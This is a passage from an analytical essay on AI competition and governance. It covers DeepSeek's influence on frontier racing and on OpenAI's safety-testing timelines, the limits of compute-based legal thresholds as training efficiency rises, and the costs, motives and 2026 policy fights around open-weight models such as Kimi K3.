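Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an American model, also cost less to train than many people assumed. Amodei said the cost was "a few $10M's", not billions. If that means $30 million, V3 cost about a fifth as much. He thought V3 came close to the performance of American models that were seven to ten months older.

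R1 had caught up with o1 faster than that, in about four months. Amodei, like Patel and colleagues, said this was because reasoning training was new and a small amount of extra compute still brought large gains. He called it a temporary "crossover point" and expected the cost to rise quickly as companies expanded this kind of training.

### Faster releases and calls for a higher barrier

Altman replied to DeepSeek on the evening of the market fall. He called R1 impressive for its price, promised "much better models" and welcomed the competition. The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’* quotes the end of his post, "we will pull up some releases," which meant that OpenAI would bring them forward. This is the clearest statement from any incumbent that DeepSeek had made it move faster. According to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From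 OpenAI*, he also seemed to reject the idea that future advances would cost less.

Amodei wanted governments to raise the barrier for China. He argued that DeepSeek's success didn't show that American export controls had failed, because they were never meant to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips. Smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would find it much harder to hide $100 billion. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips, and thought well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many. He also wanted to ban sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still legally sell to China.

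Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, so it stood to gain from the chip export controls that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended. His distinction between thousands and millions of chips is still useful. DeepSeek had acquired many of its chips before the United States banned their sale to China, and a Chinese company starting later would have had a harder time getting them.

### Which responses came first

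The dates of the companies' announcements show that several apparent responses to DeepSeek were already under way.

| Date | Announcement | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI shows results for its reasoning models o3 and o3-mini | Before V3 and R1 |
| 3 January 2025 | Microsoft plans to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year | Before R1 |
| 17 January | Altman says o3-mini will be out in about two weeks | Before R1 |
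| 21 January | OpenAI and its partners announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres over four years | After R1, before the market fall |
| 23 January | Altman says free users will get o3-mini | After R1, before the market fall |
| 24 January | Meta plans to spend $60–65 billion in 2025 | After R1, before the market fall |
| 31 January | OpenAI releases o3-mini, including to free users | After the market fall |
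| 4–6 February | Alphabet plans to spend about $75 billion in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion | After the market fall |

Stargate can't have been a reaction to R1, because a $500 billion programme takes more than a day to arrange. Meta's plan came four days after R1, which also seems too soon for a budget of that size. Alphabet and Amazon had time to reconsider, and both still announced large spending increases.

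The evidence on releases is more mixed. BGR guessed that Altman's promise referred to o3, which OpenAI had already unveiled. Altman had said o3-mini would take about two weeks, and it came out exactly two weeks later, so OpenAI apparently didn't bring it forward. The full o3 followed on 16 April, nearly four months after OpenAI unveiled it. OpenAI may have hurried other products, but these two releases aren't evidence that it did.

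DeepSeek is a more plausible cause of OpenAI's decision to give free users a reasoning model. R1 was free, and Altman promised free users access to a reasoning model three days after R1's release. OpenAI also charged developers 63% less for o3-mini than for its predecessor, o1-mini. But reasoning models were getting cheaper anyway. Patel and colleagues note that Google had released one a month before R1, at a considerably lower price, and hardly anyone had noticed. OpenAI would probably have cut its prices eventually, but DeepSeek gave it a reason to do so sooner.

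### Whether safety testing became shorter

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on new models from months to days. The newspaper had spoken to eight people who were either OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. One current tester called the cut reckless. Some OpenAI researchers also said that the company no longer tested rigorously for dangers such as help with biological weapons.

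Accounts from eight people with direct knowledge are good evidence that testing had become shorter, but the evidence that DeepSeek was the reason is much weaker. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) attributes the change to competition, particularly from open-weight developers such as DeepSeek. City AM summarises the same newspaper report and names Google, Meta and xAI as the competitors instead.

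The comparison with GPT-4 also covers two years. Testing had become shorter well before R1, so DeepSeek may have added to the pressure in 2025 but can't have started it. In July 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. The company admitted the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation can speed up tests for known dangers, but it helps less in finding abilities that nobody thought to look for. When Obsolete, an online publication about AI, asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework. This was an odd answer to a complaint about competition, because the framework contained the clause that lets OpenAI lower its standards in response to a less careful rival.

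A new developer can also add danger without changing anyone else's behaviour. DeepSeek did some safety training, and its data for R1 included 12,000 questions about harmful requests. But in a later interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei raised concerns about DeepSeek generating information about bioweapons. Users could also remove R1's safeguards, as they can with any open-weight model.

### More racing, or the same race

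The main evidence that a lower barrier intensified racing is Altman's promise, which fits the models in which an extra rival shrinks the leader's advantage and leaves the leader less time for safety work. DeepSeek's openness did little to reduce racing. In Gan's model, developers stop racing if all of them publish everything they learn, but DeepSeek published its methods while its American rivals kept most of theirs secret. Patel and colleagues expected Western developers to copy DeepSeek's improvements almost immediately, and those developers had no obligation to share their own.

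People who think the episode changed little can cite Amodei's argument that companies don't spend less when training becomes more efficient. In his view, a better model is worth so much to them that they spend as much as before, or more, to train one.

He also thought V3's low cost was roughly to be expected. He estimated that the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was perhaps a factor of two behind year-old American models on the scaling curve, so a company following the trend could have built it for about an eighth of what they cost. If the $30 million guess for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is right, V3 cost more than an eighth as much.

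Amodei had a commercial interest in saying that DeepSeek was nothing special, but OpenAI's compute budget and the hyperscalers' capital spending have both grown since, as he predicted. Those budgets should have shrunk if investors had been right that cheap training would reduce demand for chips.

Companies may, however, have spent more partly because DeepSeek frightened them, which would count as extra racing. The plans they announced before the market fall are the best available guide to what they would have spent without it, and those plans were already enormous. DeepSeek probably affected some prices, what free users received and perhaps a few release dates, but there is little sign that it changed how much the leaders invested or how quickly the frontier moved.

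This also suggests that more efficient training alone does not lower the barrier to the frontier. A newcomer can use a better method to catch up with last year's models, but a company with twenty times as many chips can use the same method to move further ahead. A general gain in efficiency should affect safety much as cheaper compute does in the model by Jensen and colleagues, so the effect depends on more than the number of companies that can afford to compete.

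### DeepSeek in late 2026

DeepSeek has since come to resemble the companies it seemed to threaten, taking its first outside investment in 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion* (2026) reported in June that it was about to raise around 50 billion yuan, and The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs* reports a further 100 billion yuan in October. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest investors. etnet's *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (2026) gives a reported valuation of 607.8 billion yuan, or about $90 billion, roughly a fourteenth of OpenAI's $1.25 trillion.

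DeepSeek's models are still much cheaper than American ones and still behind the best of them. International Business Times' *Can DeepSeek Compete With OpenAI, Google and Anthropic?* compares DeepSeek's largest model, V4-Pro, with rivals from earlier in 2026. V4-Pro led in competitive programming but scored 67.9% on a test of working independently on a computer, compared with 82.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. V4-Pro cost about $3.48 per million tokens, while Anthropic's top model cost about $25. The American companies have since released stronger models.

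DeepSeek claims better results for a smaller model it released in October. According to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*, V4.1-Flash-1017 scored 77 on a software development test, compared with 74 for Claude Opus 5, and its price per output token is less than a twentieth of Claude's. DeepSeek ran the tests itself and chose which ones to report.

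DeepSeek's low prices seem to hurt other labs behind the frontier more than the leaders. When DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, shares in its Chinese rivals MiniMax and Z.ai fell. Some analysts describe a "DeepSeek death zone" for companies that can match neither its performance nor its prices.

The gap in capability has hardly changed. Amodei put DeepSeek seven to ten months behind American models in January 2025, and he now says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. But he was right that the gap in hardware would matter more. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that weekly use of V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, quadrupled in two months to 59.2 trillion tokens. That was more than any other model on the service, although OpenRouter doesn't count use through the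 companies' own products.

DeepSeek had enough compute to train a popular model but not enough to serve everyone who wanted to use it. From 16 November it limited free users' daily usage and the length of their conversations. CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей. Старые диалоги отключают, суточный лимит заканчивается моментально* (2026) adds that users could no longer continue conversations left inactive for more than seven days.

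DeepSeek is trying to get more chips in several ways. On 1 December it published software for running its models on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to 鉅亨網's *#DeepSeek 新聞*. The same outlet reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims the published weights of DeepSeek and three other Chinese developers contain traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States restricts. If he is right, export controls have slowed DeepSeek but not cut off its access to restricted chips.

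OhmyNews reports that the largest share of DeepSeek's new funding will go to a data centre of about a gigawatt. DeepSeek has raised about $22 billion this year, well short of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates a typical site of that size costs. It will need to raise more or borrow unless it can build much more cheaply in China.

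## Whether efficiency gains undermine rules based on compute

DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the 10^25 above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. If developers keep learning to train good models with less compute, a rule based on compute could miss more and more of the models that worry regulators. But leading developers can use the same methods to build stronger models, so the rule might still cover the most capable ones.

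### The access effect and the performance effect

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) name two effects of rising efficiency. The *access effect* is that a given capability costs less to reach each year, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that any given budget, including the largest, buys a more capable model each year. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data a model needs.

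Efficiency here has two parts, the number of operations a dollar buys and the performance a developer gets from those operations. Both have improved quickly. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

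Suppose a model needs a certain level of performance before it can find serious software flaws without help. The developer with the most compute reaches that level first. A mid-sized company reaches it some years later, and eventually an individual can too. By then the first developer has a more powerful model. Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually encounter a new danger before others do.

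The timing depends on how fast efficiency rises. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today will need 10^25 in about 2.1 years. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the same drop happens in about 1.3 years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used to train the largest models has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year. The table is based on the assumptions that this growth continues, that efficiency triples each year, and that a follower never uses more than 10^25 operations on a training run.

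| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed to match today's frontier | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Follower's training run | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Leader's training run | 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | 10 times | 50 times | 250 times |

After two years, the follower can almost build the model that was best at the start, but its compute gap with the leader is 25 times as large as it was then. Reaching the frontier takes more compute than before, even though any given capability takes less.

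The gap in the last row doesn't depend on the efficiency rate, because it assumes both developers benefit equally. In practice the leader probably benefits more, because large developers can hire the people who find better methods and have become more secretive about what those people find. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in detail in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's. But fivefold annual growth in training compute may not last. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. If the compute used in frontier training runs grew only threefold a year, the gap would grow ninefold in two years instead of 25-fold.

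A growing lead also stops mattering once extra performance has no use. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and smaller developers could then catch up with the leaders. Some dangers may work the same way. If a model can already guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it is no less dangerous because a much better model exists, unless someone uses the better one for defence. The access effect therefore matters most for misuse, while the performance effect matters more for loss of control and the concentration of power.

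### How fast efficiency is rising

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the annual fall at about sixfold by its main method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which relies on the researchers' own training experiments, puts it at 2.1-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests it might be 60-fold; it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this work, and its author guesses tenfold.

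| Source | Fall in compute needed, per year | Time for 10^26 operations to become 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI newsletter, author's guess | 10-fold | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

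These figures conflict less than they seem to because each is very uncertain. The 95% range for the threefold estimate is 1.5-fold to 64-fold, which includes every other figure in the table.

Estimates of efficiency gains are uncertain partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used. Researchers often have to estimate the trend from a handful of models, and comparing only two can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would rise 244 million-fold in a year.

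The studies also measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pretraining, while later studies include some of the gains from reasoning training. MIRI measures *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly anyone can match an existing model with less compute. Followers can copy methods that the leader had to discover. Developers may also train models to do well on popular tests, which makes a small new model look closer to a large old one than it is.

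Some of the agreement between estimates is weaker than it looks because they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites three sources that all put progress at about threefold or fourfold a year. One of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), starts from the price of running models, not the compute used to train them. It finds that the price of achieving a given test result falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and attributes about threefold of this to better algorithms after allowing for cheaper chips and competition.

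A more basic problem is that some improvements save more compute in larger models, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design with 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if researchers keep comparing new models with the old design, efficiency will seem to rise every year as models get bigger, even if nobody has invented anything since. A small developer that already uses the better design and buys no more chips gains nothing from that rise.

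This could make the access effect much slower than the table suggests. The paper attributes 1,309-fold of the total 3,360-fold gain to improvements that depend on scale, which leaves less than 2.6-fold for the rest. At 2.1-fold a year, the total gain would take about eleven years, so the remainder amounts to about 9% a year. That is probably far too low as a forecast. The largest experiments used 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated from them to runs a hundred thousand times larger. They also didn't test the effect of better training data, which may account for most of the recent gains.

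It seems reasonable to plan for training efficiency to improve threefold to tenfold a year, but a regulator can't rule out much faster gains. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI systems may speed up these gains by taking over much of the research behind them.

### What the legal thresholds cover

In the European Union, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model above that threshold. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30, according to Longterm Wiki.

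The European threshold of 10^25 operations now reaches companies well behind the frontier. By Denain and Wu's formula, that much compute costs between $12 million and $56 million. Disclosures by MiniMax and Z.ai imply that they spent about $32 million and $27 million, respectively, on final training runs in a year. At the lower prices, either sum could have paid for a single run above the threshold, but neither could have paid for 10^26 operations.

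California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It probably covers all five developers at the frontier and few others. The revenue test spares small companies as training gets cheaper, but it would also spare a company that raised billions and trained a very large model before it had any sales. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, so a developer may have to count the same training run under several sets of rules.

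The American executive order of 2023 set thresholds for both models and clusters. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, notes that as of August 2024 no model had reached the order's threshold for reporting a training run. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. Some of the largest sites now exceed that many times over, and Colossus 2 has almost fifteen times that capacity. The order would have covered these sites if the government had not revoked it.

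Nobody outside the AI companies can fully check how much compute they use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the European and American rules relied on developers to report their own compute, and that no government had an independent technical way to verify the figures.

### Where compute is a poor guide to danger

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain to base rules on. A specialised biology model similar to AlphaFold takes little compute to train but could help someone design a weapon. A large general-purpose model may be much less dangerous if its developer has trained and protected it well.

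Defenders of thresholds can accept much of this. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, notes that laws use rough proxies all the time. Supporters of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, mostly wanted its 10^26 threshold to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. The number was not based on a scientific finding about when models become dangerous. Such a proxy can work as long as each new generation needs more training compute than the last.

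In September 2024, the month of the veto, OpenAI released an early version of o1, which got much of its extra ability from reasoning for longer before it answered. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A trained model can also become more capable after release if someone gives it more compute, which a count of training compute misses. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that if a dangerous amount of inference needs a large cluster, governments may already be monitoring that cluster. The problem is harder if a few dozen chips are enough.

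Distillation has a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a larger model, BERT, and took 3% as much compute to train. A rule that counted only the smaller model's training would leave out the compute used to train the larger one. But distillation passes on abilities that already exist, so it helps followers catch up more than it advances the frontier.

Lawmakers could count the larger model's compute too, but they would then need to decide how far back to go. Ball and Ramakrishnan list similar problems. Should a developer count the compute it used to create training data, or a run that failed and had to restart? If a model keeps learning after release, does training ever end? If one model discovers a more efficient design for the next, should the first model's compute count toward the second's total? Lawmakers could answer all of these questions, but states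 might answer them differently, and developers would have a reason to arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

Developers may also learn to spread training across distant sites. This wouldn't reduce the number of operations, so their legal duties would stay the same, but violations would be easier to hide because each site could be too small to attract attention. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at which monitoring starts, or asking internet companies to look for unusual data traffic. Each measure would bring more ordinary computing under surveillance, and a skilled developer might still evade the traffic checks.

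### Raising or lowering the threshold

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that a fixed threshold will eventually cover small companies that can't afford to comply. The obvious answer is to raise the threshold, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researchers who have proposed raising the European one to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. The law already lets officials change the figure but gives no formula for doing so.

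A higher threshold keeps regulators' attention on the frontier but doesn't cover a developer behind it that can now build a model with last year's dangerous abilities. To keep covering those abilities, the threshold would have to fall as efficiency rose. Starting from 10^26, a threshold that rose fivefold a year to follow the frontier would reach 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. If efficiency tripled each year, a threshold that followed a fixed capability would fall to 1.1 × 10^25 over the same period. No single threshold can serve both purposes, because the two would by then differ by a factor of 225.

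A government could set two compute thresholds, with strict duties above the higher one and lighter duties above the lower one. This would work for a while, but the lower threshold would cover more companies each year, and eventually universities and hobbyists.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, wants governments to keep the ability to stop all training of catastrophically dangerous models, so the compute threshold he supports has to fall as training becomes more efficient. He estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A proposed treaty would monitor any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which leaves a large margin today, though efficiency gains could erase it. If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that takes 100,000 H100s today would need only 16 for the same length of time in about eight years. If it rose tenfold every year, that would happen in less than four.

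He concludes that governments would probably have to restrict AI research itself to hold back progress for more than a few months. They might track leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work, which is easier while fairly few people can advance the frontier. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate, and the restrictions would work much less well once AI systems could do the research. Restricting research this severely to keep a compute threshold useful makes sense only to someone who thinks the alternative is a catastrophe.

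### Using compute as a first filter

A compute threshold does not need to be as accurate if crossing it only leads to further review. *Certified Safe* proposes a system modelled on how American regulators approve new aircraft designs. A developer planning a training run above a large compute threshold would need permission to begin. While the model trained, the developer and the regulator would agree on safety requirements and on an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after it had passed these tests.

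Compute suits this first step because, before training starts, a developer knows roughly how much it will use. A rule based on dangerous abilities could apply only once someone had found them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such a rule would give developers a reason not to look.

When a compute threshold is used as a filter to choose which models to test, the tests can clear harmless large models, but dangerous small ones are never tested. A regulator could lower the threshold to catch more of them, but would then have more models to examine with the same staff. *Certified Safe* treats the compute threshold as a weak point of its own plan and asks researchers to look for something better.

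### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to large developers, whatever models they build. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute alone in 2024, while Z.ai's research compute cost $216 million in the year it disclosed.

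Regulating large developers instead of individual models avoids most of the problems with counting compute. The rules would cover a large developer's small reasoning models, distilled models and models used only inside the company. Regulators wouldn't need to decide when an update becomes a new model, because the company could regularly report any new abilities it had found in its systems. Regulators could also examine things that model thresholds don't cover, such as how well the company guards valuable research secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems.

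The paper compares regulating frontier AI with regulating finance, where regulators supervise banks as well as individual products because a bank's conduct can make a safe product risky overnight. A drug stays much the same after approval, so regulators can approve it once. Frontier AI seems closer to banking, since developers update their models often and new ways to attack them keep appearing.

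A company could try to avoid the spending threshold by splitting its spending among several legal entities. Courts and regulators already deal with this in banking and corporate law, and it would be easy to spot among so few developers. The threshold would still need revising, since spending grows quickly. If Z.ai's research spending tripled each year, it would pass $1 billion in about a year and a half. But lawmakers can follow company budgets more easily than changes in training methods. They could also combine the two tests and cover any company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations.

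Company-based rules depend on the barrier to the frontier staying high, so that only a few companies can afford to compete there and regulators can supervise them closely. The rules do much less about the access effect. If many small developers could build models that helped people make biological weapons, rules triggered by high spending would not cover them, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no "very good answer" to this problem. They suggest that a government might then have to restrict who can own or use such models, which would seriously reduce personal liberty. They are more confident about making hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure harder to attack.

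### Preparing before others catch up

Pilz and colleagues put much of their hope in the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to people who would misuse it. If efficiency rises by a factor of *e* each year, a follower with 1/*k* of the leader's compute catches up with a given capability after:

years of warning = ln *k* ÷ ln *e*

| Follower's compute | Efficiency rises 3-fold a year | 10-fold | 60-fold |
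|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the leader's | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2 years | 1.1 years |
| A thousandth | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the American security think tank CNAS, similarly estimated that countries that can't buy better chips would match a frontier model two to three years later through better algorithms alone. The estimate assumes that those algorithms remain widely available. The paper concluded that limits on compute slow the spread of a capability but don't stop it.

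The real warning time is often shorter than it would be from efficiency gains alone, because developers behind the frontier also buy more chips, distil stronger models or steal them. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed models in cyber skills, and anyone can download one instead of training their own.

Governments could still use that time to require leading developers to test for dangerous abilities and report what they found. If a model could help design a pathogen, officials could tighten controls on laboratory equipment and make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen orders. If a model could break into computer systems, its developer could use it to find and fix flaws before attackers could exploit them with weaker models. A leading developer could also run far more copies of its model than most attackers could run of theirs, which would help even when the attackers'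 models were almost as good.

This depends on the leader finding the danger first, but users sometimes discover abilities that testers missed. It also depends on defence being possible, and even a very good protein model may not be able to find a cure for a toxin that a slightly weaker model helped design. Companies may have little reason to build defences for other people, so governments might have to pay for them. Some defences would need access to private messages or sensitive networks, which creates its own risks.

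Slowing the frontier would let followers get closer to the leaders, but it wouldn't shorten the warning time for capabilities the leaders had already found. Pilz and colleagues think a joint pause would probably work only while few developers could build the dangerous model. If a developer found its model uncontrollable and locked it away, rising efficiency would still let someone less careful build the same model. If the developer published the weights instead, there would be no warning time.

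## Open-weight releases as a way around the barrier

Publishing a model's weights lets everyone else skip the most expensive part of building it. The weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, but anyone who downloads them pays only to run and adapt the model. One developer's spending therefore gives competitors, universities and criminals much the same capability. They all still need chips, and how many depends on what they want to do.

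### What it costs to use Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day, it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular ranking for one kind of coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the page that accompanies the weights, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 104 billion for each token.

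ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations. If that is a fair upper limit for K3, its final run cost at most $24–112 million by Denain and Wu's formula. Final runs used 12–23% of research compute at Z.ai and MiniMax. If K3's share was similar, the experiments before its final run would have cost another $80–800 million.

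Someone who downloads K3 pays none of this. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, says the model takes up about 1.56 terabytes of memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips has about 2.3 terabytes, enough to hold a copy. At an assumed rent of $6 per chip-hour, that server would cost about $420,000 a year. An occasional user can instead pay a hosting company $3 per million tokens the model reads and $15 per million it writes.

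Modifying the model is cheaper still. By the same rule of thumb as for DeepSeek V3, *fine-tuning* K3 (training it a little further) on a billion tokens would take:

6 × 104 billion × 1 billion ≈ 6.2 × 10^20 operations

At 25% utilisation, an H800 chip would need about 700 hours, which would cost $1,050 to $2,100. The job would need many chips at once to hold the model and would probably run less efficiently, but a small company could afford even ten times that price.

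Serving a mass market, by contrast, can soon use as much compute as training. Producing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the roughly 2 × 10^25 operations used to train K3 would produce about 96 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash recently handled 59.2 trillion tokens a week on OpenRouter alone. With that much traffic, K3 would match its training compute in about 11 days, or somewhat longer if the host saved and reused its work on repeated text.

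| Task | Rough cost for K3 | Cost after the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments before the final run | $80–800 million | None |
| Final training run | $24–112 million | None |
| Fine-tuning on a billion tokens | $1,000–20,000 | The same |
| Running one copy for a year | $420,000 | The same |
| Serving a mass market | As much compute as training, every few weeks | The same |

The compute barrier almost disappears for a group that wants to run one copy of K3, but it remains for a company that wants to serve millions of people and for anyone who wants to build a better model.

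### Why companies give models away

Meta makes most of its money from advertising. Mark Zuckerberg argued in 2024 that publishing the weights of its Llama models didn't hurt the company because selling access to them wasn't its business. Meta changed course in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which Epoch AI lists as available only through Meta's own service. In August it published weights again, this time for Muse Glimmer. Hindustan Times reported that Zuckerberg wanted lower American barriers for open models.

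OpenAI sells access to its models, and the model it gave away was much weaker than its best. It released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before launching GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took about 13 times as much compute to train, though it calls that estimate speculative. Google similarly publishes the weights of its Gemma models and keeps its leading Gemini models closed.

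Companies that trail the frontier have more to gain from openness. ChinaTalk says Chinese developers gave up revenue in return for trust, brand recognition and users around the world. In *Why China is suddenly flooding the market with powerful AI models* (2025), Yoon argued that openness also lets them draw on foreign developers, who improve the models at their own expense. This fits DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which were unfamiliar companies and would have struggled to sell closed models.

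Xiaomi, which released its MiMo-V2.6 models in September, is closer to Meta's position because it mainly sells phones and other devices. France's Mistral offers customers independence from American suppliers, and a model they can run themselves makes that offer more credible.

The Chinese government has its own interest in openness. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the Japanese company Rakuten built its largest model on DeepSeek V3, partly with Japanese government money, and that Singapore's flagship model uses Alibaba's Qwen. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI.

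None of these motives guarantees that releases will continue. Yoon warned that Chinese companies might eventually restrict access to protect their revenue. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* says that in early 2026 Alibaba kept its best model closed for the first time, apparently for business reasons. DeepSeek now has outside investors, who may want it to do the same.

### Attempts to restrict releases in 2026

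On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on advanced AI. A company would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model took at least 10^26 operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's top ten. According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached the compute threshold, so that test alone would not have covered any of them. K3 does exceed the parameter threshold.

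China's proposed export controls would not cover models that are already public, so developers have a reason to release models before the rules become final. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Foreign customers would then depend on Chinese suppliers much as customers of closed American models depend on American ones.

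The consultation ended on 15 November, but companies had already begun to change what they released. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship without publishing the weights. The proposal may have influenced Alibaba's decision, though the company had made a similar choice before the draft appeared. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing is showing that it can cut off the supply of open models without yet doing so.

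The American government has considered restrictions on open-weight models but has mostly moved away from them. Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models* describes a July letter against broad limits on open weights, signed by Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and others. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that many signatories had business interests in open models, and cites a *New York Times* report that the White House preferred bans on particular Chinese models to a general ban. According to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, even though OpenAI signed the letter.

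On 4 August, the White House told companies that its voluntary testing programme would not cover open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports. Exempting open-weight models from testing is odd for anyone worried about misuse, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released, whereas developers can still withdraw the models that the programme does test.

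### How far open models lag behind

Researchers usually measure the lag by finding the first closed model that did at least as well as a given open one. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, writes this as:

gap = *D* − *T*

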